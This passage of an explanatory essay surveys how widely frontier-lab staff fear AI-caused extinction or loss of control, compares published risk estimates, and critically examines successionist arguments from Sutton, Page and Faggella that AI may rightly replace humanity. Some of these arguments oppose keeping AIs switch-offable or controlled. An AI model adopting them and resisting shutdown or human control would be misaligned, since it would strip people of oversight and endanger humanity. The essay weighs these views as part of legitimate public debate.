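It is less clear how owning shares in their company affects employees' willingness to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to go public within a year, so many of their employees could soon become rich, and a slowdown at their own company alone might cost them a lot of money. But the signers asked for tools that would slow all the leading companies together, which would do less harm to any one company's position. Some critics suspect that the labs benefit from such warnings, Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, because the warnings advertise powerful products or help bring in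 regulation that favours the biggest companies. Owning shares is therefore a stronger reason not to support a unilateral pause than not to sign this statement.

The labs' own positions made signing easier. Anthropic had argued in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause dangerous AI work. It announced its support on the day the statement came out and noted that its chief executive had signed. OpenAI then said that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to the tools needed to do so. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* counts more than 1,290 signers, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company.

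Anthropic, whose leaders had gone furthest in supporting the letter, also had the highest share of signers, and Google had the lowest. This could be because employees are more willing to sign with their leaders' approval, or because worried founders started Anthropic and worried people prefer to work there. The organisers had probably collected most of the launch-day signatures before either company announced its support, so the announcements can't explain much of the difference, though seeing the chief executive's name on the list might.

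When an employer approves of a letter, signing it carries little risk, so a signature is weaker evidence of strong conviction. Fear is also a less likely reason for not signing. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, so few of the roughly 90% of employees who didn't sign can have worried that signing would get them fired. Compared with non-signers at a company that disliked the letter, more of them must have been indifferent, busy, unaware of it or opposed to it.

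Lab employees also sign letters that their employers don't want. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on its use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. In April 2026, hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work, according to organisers cited in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). These letters are about military use, but signing them is stronger evidence of conviction than signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which addressed its request to the government and put no pressure on the labs. They also show that hundreds of lab employees will put pressure on their own company if they care enough.

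Agreeing with the statement became even easier after July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the day after the statement's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reports that in September Amodei wrote that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves AI models, and that Altman and Musk publicly agreed. Anthropic employees who signed in July had agreed only that the world may need the option of slowing down, which was less than their chief executive was calling for by September.

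## What lab employees said in public and anonymously in late 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" in posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces.

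In one post about his colleagues, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". A few days later he told the BBC that staff at the labs were frightened, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). He also said there was "a strong chance" that AI would end humanity in the near term if its development wasn't slowed soon.

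What Coxon knows of his colleagues' fears depends on what they told him, and people choose whom they confide in.

### What would confirm Coxon's claim

The claim is vague about who it covers and what probability it implies. "The people building AI" can't mean all of them, because Coxon has also said that many at OpenAI haven't taken in what is at stake. It could mean most of them, or only the researchers he knew well. "Could" fits a 1% chance as well as a 60% one. The deadline is the most specific part: the end of the decade, which was about four years away.

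No lab seems to have published an anonymous survey asking a random sample of its technical staff how likely AI is to kill everyone by the end of 2030. Such a survey could settle whether Coxon was right. He would be, in any ordinary sense of his words, if most of them said 5% or more, but if most said 0.1%, his claim would describe his friends rather than technical staff in general. Without a survey, the next best evidence is how colleagues reacted to his post.

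Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied within an hour and a half that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for getting an AI far more capable than people to act as people intend.

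Hubinger's deadline is later than Coxon's, because "within the next decade" runs to 2036. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would come to about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger said more than 10%, and he may well expect some years to be more dangerous than others, so 4% isn't his own estimate. But someone could accept his figure and still think that humanity will very probably survive the decade.

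Several other employees described their colleagues' views as well as their own. Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind that summer, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, wrote that AI developers think what they are building might lead to extinction or something comparably bad, perhaps within a few years. He added that concern generally rises with seniority, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*.

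If Marks is right about seniority, the people who know most about unreleased systems are the most worried. The other evidence is weak. Seniority made little difference in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but few of its respondents could have worked at frontier labs. Senior people were prominent among the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, but its organisers seem to have sought them out.

Other employees were alarmed but didn't go as far as Coxon. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but called the current pace "frankly terrifying". Hours before Coxon's announcement, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure (Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes the post).

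The New York Times saw messages from an internal Anthropic chat, and its report also ran in The Straits Times as *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote of Coxon's comments. Another wrote approvingly that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Because these messages were private, it is hard to believe that Anthropic's staff voice such fears only for an audience. The messages don't show how many employees share these fears, because "we've all" may refer to the members of one chat in a company of several thousand people.

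Many of those who backed Coxon also had jobs that involve thinking about catastrophe. Hubinger, Marks and Turner worked on safety, as does Julie Steele of OpenAI, who said that AI companies needed to slow down. Their peers are likely to be other safety researchers. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his impression of his colleagues probably reflects a different part of the workforce, making it more informative than one more safety researcher's would be.

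Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares many of Coxon's worries, gives a more mixed picture of Anthropic. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* he writes that its technical staff show a much greater sense of responsibility than people at other labs. But conversations there convinced him that much of the company doesn't share this culture. He describes people who expect to "muddle through" because they are better at running things than their rivals, and who believe all the problems are ordinary.

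Some of the people who spoke up in September may already have held their opinions for some time. Mowshowitz calls what followed Coxon's posts a *preference cascade*, in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves voice it once they see others doing so. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told the Times that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too extreme. Some opinions had also changed. Coxon said that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face had increased his concern, and Clark had not had his doubts before.

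### The Palisade Research interviews

On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon resigned, Reuters reported on frominside.ai, a website with video interviews of current and former lab employees. The nonprofit Palisade Research, which studies the danger of losing control of AI, had filmed 22 interviews and released 12 at launch.

Palisade wants nobody to build AI more capable than humans yet, according to Infobae's *Un investigador de Anthropic advierte que casi todos los humanos van a* (2026), and in its FAQ it broadly agrees with Coxon. Palisade warns that its interviewees are not representative of lab staff. According to Smartmania's summary of the FAQ, Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

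Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put it at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to the Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Nanda's 10% is a minimum, so his estimate may be closer to Irving's than it appears. Irving is now chief scientist of a nonprofit called Resolution, so only Nanda was working at a frontier lab when he gave his estimate.

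Others in the series gave no number. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said it was "anybody's guess" whether AI would lead to a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or everyone's death. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said that a superintelligence would be about as powerful as a god and that probably nobody would control it. Rosie Campbell, who also left in 2024, complained that OpenAI had become more siloed and that it was getting harder to influence where the technology was going. Her complaint is about how the company works, like those Gladstone AI had collected earlier.

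Only one of the 12 people in the launch set, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic, although Anthropic's staff had been the most vocal on X. The series therefore doesn't support even a rough comparison of the labs.

On 15 November Palisade also published an hour-long interview with Tao Lin of Anthropic, whose team checks the requests people send to Claude and blocks dangerous ones. Lin expects AI to match the best human experts in almost every field by around the end of 2027. He thinks it very likely that nearly everyone will eventually become unemployable, and wants companies to slow their research to about a quarter of its current pace.

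Lin also said there was perhaps a 20% chance that AI would remove humanity from the equation altogether. In the same answer he said he did not find direct extinction that likely, because an AI could take control without killing most people and might do better by making a deal with them. He put the chance of such a takeover at less than 50%. The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports that he compared it to the film *WALL-E*, in which people live comfortably but are not in charge of anything.

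News coverage soon dropped the qualification. IBTimes UK's *'Human Employment Will Go Away'* presented Lin's 20% as the chance that AI could cause humanity's extinction. Another IBTimes UK article, *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become 'Permanently*, described it as the chance of humanity losing meaningful control. A reader who saw only the first article would think that Lin and Hubinger were estimating the same event and that Lin's figure was twice Hubinger's minimum.

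Townhall's *An AI Researcher Predicts a Jobless Future and Total Welfare Dependence* (2026) reports that Lin described his outlook as broadly shared at Anthropic. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that he also said "We live in a bubble". He meant that he would never meet the people his work makes angry, but living in a bubble can also make one's own opinions seem more common than they are.

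### The employees who laughed

Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian account of a BBC article, reports that the BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. Some of them thought the warnings were overblown and responded with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". They argued that talk of extinction often depends on very hypothetical scenarios and lacks concrete evidence.

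One of the anonymous sources, a former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon when they both worked there, thought his new fear seemed exaggerated because he offered so little detail or evidence. For example, Coxon had mentioned AI agents making and using biological weapons without explaining how they would do it. The criticism is fair, since Coxon's posts mostly report what people believe and contain little argument for it, but it doesn't show that the belief is uncommon among his colleagues.

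It is hard to tell what the laughter meant. Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years and now runs a safety research company, said it was partly because people in the industry had discussed the idea for many years and had not woken up the week before thinking that AI was going to kill everyone. If he is right, some of those who laughed were amused that the public had only just noticed. Others presumably found the idea silly.

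Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, disagreed more directly. He said there was no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. Hubinger could agree with that statement as worded, because it is compatible with quite a high p(doom). Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction doesn't think it is inevitable.

None of the BBC's sceptics gave a probability in Mesazhi's account. Some may think the chance is practically zero, while others may think it is 2% and that Coxon made it sound like 50%. They also seem to worry about other things. Jain mentioned users and hackers getting around models' safety restrictions, and the article mentions growing concern about military uses of AI.

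The companies that Mesazhi names do not include Anthropic, where many of Coxon's public supporters worked. This fits Mowshowitz's impression that Anthropic's technical staff take the danger more seriously than people elsewhere. Anthropic's absence could also just reflect whom the BBC knew or managed to reach.

### Figures from executives

Executives had talked about such risks long before Coxon resigned. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That phrase is much broader than extinction. It could include a dictator using AI to stay in power permanently, and perhaps a disaster from which humanity recovers.

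According to Ghaffary, Elon Musk has put the probability that AI destroys humanity as high as 20%, but neither she nor Axios gives his exact words or the date. Sam Altman gave no number in his best-known warning, a 2023 blog post in which he wrote that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world".

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, joined the board of its nonprofit in the week Coxon resigned. He wrote that if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects us to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could die. His overall estimate of the risk also depends on how likely he thinks it is that better alignment comes first.

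| Speaker | Position | Figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Anthropic, head of Alignment Science | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Nanda | Google DeepMind, research scientist | At least 10% | Human extinction, no date given |
| Irving | Formerly OpenAI and DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction, no date given |
| Lin | Anthropic, safeguards team | About 20% | AI removes humanity from the equation |
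| Amodei | Anthropic, chief executive | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Musk | SpaceX, chief executive | Up to 20% | AI destroys humanity |

These figures shouldn't be averaged, because they cover different outcomes and periods. Nobody in the table gave a low figure. In the latest AI Impacts survey the median was 10%, but a quarter of respondents said 1% or less. Some people at the labs must think the same, but a researcher who thinks the risk is 0.5% has little reason to announce it, and few journalists would report it.

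### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people suspect that lab employees talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. The journalist Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing. The suspicion was especially strong in September because Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing.

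Townhall shares this suspicion, and adds that the big labs could benefit from government restrictions that hurt smaller rivals. It also asks why developers of open-source AI seem less worried if the danger is real. A simple answer is that someone who thinks a technology might kill everyone is unlikely to choose a job giving it away.

Employees deny that their warnings are marketing. Coxon wrote that his was "not a marketing stunt", and the people in Palisade's videos said that their concerns were sincere. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. These denials don't prove much on their own, since a person taking part in a marketing stunt would deny it too. Thomas's offer can't be tested, because nobody can trade shares for humanity's survival. Mary Phuong of DeepMind instead said in the Palisade series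 that people should certainly be suspicious of what she says, because a lab pays her (Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* quotes her in Italian).

The content of the warnings is better evidence of sincerity. A company that wanted to frighten people into admiring its product would hardly want its head of alignment science to write that it has no plan for controlling the next generation. Coxon accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly and left. Anthropic employees also wrote the same things in internal chat as in public, though if the warnings were marketing, they would have a reason to talk differently among themselves. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* also points out that Musk has been warning about existential risk for more than a decade, since long before xAI had anything to sell.

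Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors, devoted 94 of its 335 pages to warnings, including one that AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes. The company's shares started trading on 19 November, four days after Palisade published the Lin interview. The warnings didn't stop the offering from raising $93.5 billion, but that doesn't show that they helped sell it.

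The charge is more plausible for executives than for their staff. Amodei speaks for a company whose reputation depends on being more careful than its rivals, and he has an obvious interest in rules that suit it. A researcher who owns some shares has a much weaker reason to lie about extinction, and would also be lying to friends and family.

Critics also ask why people who are so afraid keep working at the labs. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Lin went further, saying it can be right to work on making AI more powerful even if one thinks it will probably kill everyone. Some of this reasoning is probably self-serving, but it means that staying in the job isn't good evidence that an employee secretly thinks AI is safe.

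Another objection accepts that the employees are sincere. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. This is a good reason not to treat Hubinger's 10% as a measurement of the danger, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether he believes it, because people can sincerely hold mistaken beliefs that make their work seem important.

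### How each source selects its speakers

People who resign in public are unhappy enough to leave and willing to say why, and even among them, extinction isn't always the main fear. Turner quit DeepMind over Google's deal with the Pentagon, which he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October because he thought the company was not nearly careful enough, but Mowshowitz notes that Robinson isn't very worried about existential risk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had already counted at least ten people who left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology, but such counts don't show how many left because they thought AI might kill everyone.

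Replies on X overrepresent employees who agreed with Coxon. Those who shared his fears could support a popular post and win thousands of likes. An employee who thought he was wrong would have had to dismiss the risk of human extinction in front of a frightened public that already distrusted the company they worked for. Such an employee might well prefer to answer anonymously, for example by saying "Lol" to a BBC reporter.

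Neither Palisade nor the BBC was trying to measure how common a view is. Palisade's contacts are mostly people who already think about losing control of AI, and the BBC wrote about employees who don't believe the warnings. The Times spoke to a dozen employees about colleagues who were organising to raise awareness of the risks, and people involved in that kind of organising know others who are too.

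These sources show how widely opinions range. Some people who have worked on frontier AI put the chance of extinction at 50%, and others with similar experience find the subject funny. But very small minorities could have produced all of this testimony. LinkedIn listed 5,567 people working at Anthropic in July. If only 2% of them put the chance of extinction above 10%, that would be about 111 people, several times as many as Palisade filmed. And if only 2% of the staff at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind thought the danger was a joke, the BBC could easily have found enough of them for an article.

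## The view that AI may rightly replace humanity, and who holds it

Most of the lab employees who spoke up in late 2026 assumed that losing the future to AI would be a disaster. A few prominent people in AI disagree. One is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who thinks people should not resist being succeeded by AI. He pioneered *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and he received the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, in 2025.

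Views like his are easy to misreport because "welcoming an AI takeover" can mean anything from wanting competent machines to run the government to approving of human extinction.

### Five things people may mean

*AI governs while humans flourish.* In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, hugely intelligent machines run a society whose human members have everything they need. This would be an AI takeover in which nobody had to die. It could satisfy Joel, the imaginary engineer who would call the handover a success if people could live out their lives in comfort.

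*Humans merge with machines.* People add electronics to their brains, or copy their minds into computers, until the difference between humans and AIs disappears. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who joined Google in 2012, has promoted this idea for decades. Elon Musk, who fears AI takeover, also wants a kind of merger. He testified that his brain-chip company Neuralink pursues "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis" (Roytburg 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

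*Humanity fades out voluntarily.* Each generation has fewer children, perhaps because people prefer the company of AIs, until the last human dies of old age. Nobody is killed or coerced.

*AI displaces humans against their will but carries on something valuable.* Machines kill people or permanently displace them, then do science, make art or enjoy their own existence.

*Extinction is good in itself.* Some philosophers believe life contains so much suffering that it would be better if nobody existed, and some environmentalists think other species would be better off without us. Most of them oppose killing and want people to stop having children instead. They are not successionists, because they would be just as satisfied if no AI replaced humanity.

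The usual definition of an existential catastrophe, which covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, applies to the five positions as follows:

| Position | Do humans survive? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| AI governs while humans flourish | Yes | Yes, if people can never take power back |
| Humans merge with machines | In a changed form | Depends on whether the merged beings count as human |
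| Humanity fades out voluntarily | No | Yes |
| AI displaces humans against their will | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Extinction is good in itself | No | Yes |

Under this definition, a permanent AI government is a catastrophe even if it is kind and everyone living under it is delighted. Some people would reply that humans who choose such a government are using their power rather than losing it. That may be true of the generation that chooses it, but their grandchildren could not reverse the choice.

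A voluntary fade-out also counts, although many people would see nothing terrible in it. If extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early death it causes, an extinction that causes neither is not bad. Others think losing all future human lives, art and discoveries would be a tragedy, however gently it happened.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term "existential risk", defined it differently in 2002, as the risk of losing Earth-originating intelligent life or its potential. Such life could include AI. Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent an existential catastrophe but disagree about whether a thriving civilisation of machines would be a catastrophe or a success. The AI Impacts surveys avoid this problem by asking about human extinction and the disempowerment of the human species.

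### Does it matter what a mind is made of?

David A. Price's Wall Street Journal essay of October 2025 on the "cheerful apocalyptics" attributes to them the belief that silicon and biology are just different materials for consciousness, and that the biological kind is worth no more. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* has long excerpts. Price is a critic of the view, but this part is a fair summary of a common argument, which goes like this:

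1. A being matters morally because of its mind, for example because it can feel, understand or care about things.
2. Whether something has a mind depends on how it works and not on what it is made of.
3. A machine that worked in the right way would therefore matter as much as a human, and one with a richer mind might matter more.
4. So a future full of such machines could be as good as a human future, or better.

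The roboticist Hans Moravec illustrated step 2 in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a patient's brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time, while the patient stays awake and notices no change. If the patient is still conscious at the end, consciousness doesn't need brain tissue.

Some scientists and philosophers reject step 2 because they think consciousness requires a living body. But even someone who accepts all four steps has a reason to worry, because the argument shows only that machines could be conscious, not that the ones that replace us would be. We couldn't find out by asking them, since a system trained on human writing can talk about its feelings whether or not it has any. If the machines had no experiences, they might fill the galaxy with cities and laboratories that were of no value to anyone.

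One reply is that AIs might also turn out to have far richer experiences than ours. That is possible, but it isn't a good reason to replace humanity now, because we know that humans are conscious, and we couldn't bring humanity back if we later found out that its replacements were not. A successionist who is willing to wait can accept this and say only that we should hand over to AIs once we know enough.

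Another reply is that something other than consciousness matters. Sutton told Price that humans are "the most interesting part of the universe right now" but might not always be. If being interesting is what matters, an unconscious machine might qualify. But it is hard to see why an interesting universe would be worth having if no one were there to experience it.

### Are AIs our children?

Sutton told Price that AIs differ from other inventions because they are analogous to children. He asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Spelled out, his argument is something like this:

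1. It is normal, and usually good, for children to outlive their parents, surpass them and choose their own goals.
2. AIs come from human knowledge and effort, so they are humanity's children.
3. We should therefore be proud if they surpass us, and should not insist on controlling them.

Moravec had used the same comparison in *Mind Children*. He expected intelligent machines to work for us for a while and then seek their own fortunes, as grown children do, while humanity faded away like an elderly parent. His vision is usually remembered as more cheerful. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) names him and Kurzweil as earlier proponents of today's techno-utopian dream, and quotes a scholar who calls their imagined future a "fantastic paradise" in which AI improves mankind. Moravec worked at Carnegie Mellon University, decades before any of the frontier labs existed.

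The comparison with children is weaker than it looks, because although parents can't switch their children off, society has police and prisons for those who grow up to be murderers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a related problem when he interviewed Sutton. He said that the Nazis were human too, and that we would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis even if they were closely related to us.

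Patel suggested that we should give AIs sound values such as honesty, as good parents do with their children, without planning their whole lives. Musk drew the same lesson from parenting when he testified that nobody can control a very smart child who has grown up, but that parents can instil values beforehand, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Sutton was doubtful and asked Patel whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but pointed out that people still give their children a good education.

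Sutton also told Patel that we can choose whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them. This undermines step 2, because if kinship with AIs is a choice, people who don't see them as family aren't making a mistake.

The most serious difference between building a successor to humanity and having a child is consent. A company that builds a successor makes the decision for eight billion people, most of whom nobody has asked, while a couple who have a baby mainly change their own lives, and the baby joins a world with rules that apply to everyone.

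Sutton replied that most people don't have much influence anyway, for example over who controls nuclear weapons or governments. He also said we should avoid feeling that being here first entitles us to the future. He thinks it is "kind of aggressive" to demand that the future go the way one wants, and that people should concentrate on their own lives and families.

This answer is unconvincing. Having little say over nuclear weapons is a reason to want more, and it doesn't entitle anyone to take away the say people still have over other things. The advice to concentrate on one's own life would also rule out building the successors, since few projects are less local than creating the beings who will run the world.

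Later in the same conversation, though, Sutton said that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people" and called this very important. If he means it, he can't approve of AI displacing humans against their will. He might even have to oppose a handover that a few companies arranged without asking anyone else.

### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is said to have called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Philosophers had long used this word for people who discount the suffering of animals. Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

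1. It is wrong to discount someone's interests because of the group they belong to, as racists do.
2. A species is a group of this kind.
3. So it is wrong to favour a human over an AI with equally strong interests just because the human is human.
4. So it is wrong to prefer a future that belongs to humans over one that belongs to AIs.

The first three steps would give AIs the same protection as humans, if AIs have interests. But they don't give AIs a right to take our place, just as a family that moves in next door matters as much as yours but has no right to your house. The people alive today have plans and families and want to go on living, and these are good reasons not to kill them, whatever their species.

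A successionist might answer that there could be trillions of AIs, whose happiness would outweigh the deaths of eight billion humans. Some utilitarians would have to accept this argument, but it would also justify killing the people of any country to make room for a larger and happier population, which most people find monstrous. And never building the AIs would deprive no one, since they would not exist.

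A better reply is that everyone alive today will be dead in about 120 years anyway, and we don't consider it a catastrophe that other people will have replaced them. If the replacements could be AIs with minds as good as ours, the argument goes, it's unclear why it should matter that they aren't human.

This may be the hardest successionist argument to answer, but it only supports humanity fading out voluntarily.

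It doesn't justify speeding up the process. People can also want grandchildren, or want their language and music to survive, without thinking AIs are worth less, just as parents favour their own children without thinking other children matter less.

The interests of people alive today can also be a reason to build AI faster. Someone with an incurable disease may accept a 5% risk of extinction in exchange for a good chance of a cure. That person is not a successionist, because they are taking the risk in order to survive.

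### What Larry Page is supposed to have said

The best-known version of Page's remark comes from Musk, who repeated it under oath in April 2026 during his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), Musk testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page replied this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk said he called that insane and Page called him a speciesist.

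Musk opposes the view he describes, and he had a lot to gain from the story. He was trying to convince a jury that he had helped to found OpenAI as a safe, charitable alternative to Google. He also owned a competing AI company, xAI. He and Page had fallen out, and by Musk's account, Page never spoke to him again after Musk recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google. The conversation had taken place eleven years earlier, and Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told", so Musk's memory of it may have become neater with time and retelling.

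The physicist Max Tegmark is a second witness to Page's general outlook. Landymore, citing Price's essay, reports that Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* recalls Page arguing at Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. (Slashdot's excerpt dates the conversation to 2017, the year the book came out.) Tegmark isn't neutral either, since he co-founded the organisation behind the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

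Tegmark's version is milder than Musk's, since a person can find digital life desirable and still expect humans to share the universe with it. Roytburg reports that, in Musk's telling, Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, so he may have thought the question about extinction was silly and answered flippantly. *Can Humanity Survive AI* adds that Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense", but this is also second-hand.

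Page was running Google in 2015, a year after it bought DeepMind. He is therefore the most powerful person said to hold the view, but the evidence is weakest in his case because all of it comes from other people.

### Sutton on why succession is inevitable

Sutton has explained his own views many times, so there is no need to rely on his critics. He told Patel that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable, for four reasons:

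1. Humanity has no government or organisation that could impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps but said that they allow for very different futures. Others might dispute steps 1 and 4. Countries have agreed to ban biological weapons without a world government, so step 1 doesn't show that nobody can restrain a technology. Step 4 is doubtful among humans, since the cleverest physicists rarely run countries, but it looks stronger if the gap in intelligence between AI and humans is as big as the one between humans and chimpanzees.

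Even a perfect argument that succession is inevitable would only predict it, not show that it is good. Death is inevitable too, and few people think that makes it good. Sutton agrees that succession could turn out well or badly, and he gives separate reasons for being positive about it. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, planets with life, and now designed beings. He says animals and humans can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds will understand themselves and be able to design others.

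This is an inspiring story, but a later stage isn't better just because it comes later. Price thinks the cheerful apocalyptics are repeating the old maxim that might makes right. That criticism seems apt if someone uses step 4 to justify the outcome, though Sutton mostly uses it to predict one. Landymore objects instead that successionists call humanity expendable while giving it a vital role in the history of the universe. These ideas are compatible, since humanity could be vital at one stage of that history and expendable afterward.

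Sutton's tone has varied with his audience. According to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, he asked in a 2015 talk whether it would be "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life" if everything went wrong and AI killed everyone. In July 2023 he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

At a Toronto conference the same year, Sutton mostly talked about humans and AIs living together. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he wanted people to treat some advanced AIs more like citizens than tools, and to cooperate with them as humans with different goals already cooperate with each other. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. He also warned that AIs we suppressed might one day assert themselves as our successors.

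Price asked Sutton directly whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. He answered that there is nothing sacred about human DNA, and that if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". He was willing to accept extinction under a condition that he didn't claim was true, which is far from hoping for it.

He also doesn't seem to expect a massacre. At a conference in Shanghai in September 2025, he said that fear of AI is exaggerated and stoked by people who benefit from that fear, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). In *The future of AI*, the summary of a talk he gave in February 2026, Sutton (2026) calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and recommends meeting it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. He might well have looked like an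 optimist in a survey that asked only for the probability of catastrophe.

Of these four men, only Sutton has both worked as a scientist for a frontier lab and defended succession in his own words, but he no longer works at such a lab. He led Google's research in Edmonton before joining the start-up Keen Technologies, according to The Logic's *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry ‘groupthink’*. He has since left Keen to found a small company, Oak Lab, as BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports. It is unclear whether he was still at DeepMind when he spoke in 2023. Rifat lists him as a research scientist there, but *Can Humanity Survive AI* calls him a former one by July.

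Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a current Google vice-president, appeared with Sutton in Toronto. He agreed with many of Sutton's points, but Rifat doesn't report that he wanted AI to replace anyone. He said there are almost no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is only limited reassurance, since humans have wiped out many species unintentionally. The speakers also agreed that technological progress can look inevitable when it isn't, and that individual decisions can matter, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's four steps.

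### Daniel Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella runs an AI market research business and organises events about what should come after humanity. He thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be a *worthy successor*, which he defines as an AI so capable and wise that people would "gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, decide where life goes next. The quotation comes from an article about one of his events, which the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted.

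The definition requires only that the successor be in charge, so it could fit an AI that looks after humans or one that lets them die out. Faggella himself emphasizes what comes after humans. He wrote in an invitation that the event was about "posthuman transition", not AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity". He told Price, in cruder language, that creatures with opposable thumbs will not go on holding all moral value until the end of the universe.

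Faggella's view applies only to a "worthy" successor, so he could still call it a catastrophe if an AI wiped us out and then spent eternity making paperclips. Someone who agrees with him could also want labs to slow down, because nobody yet knows how to build a worthy successor or recognise one.

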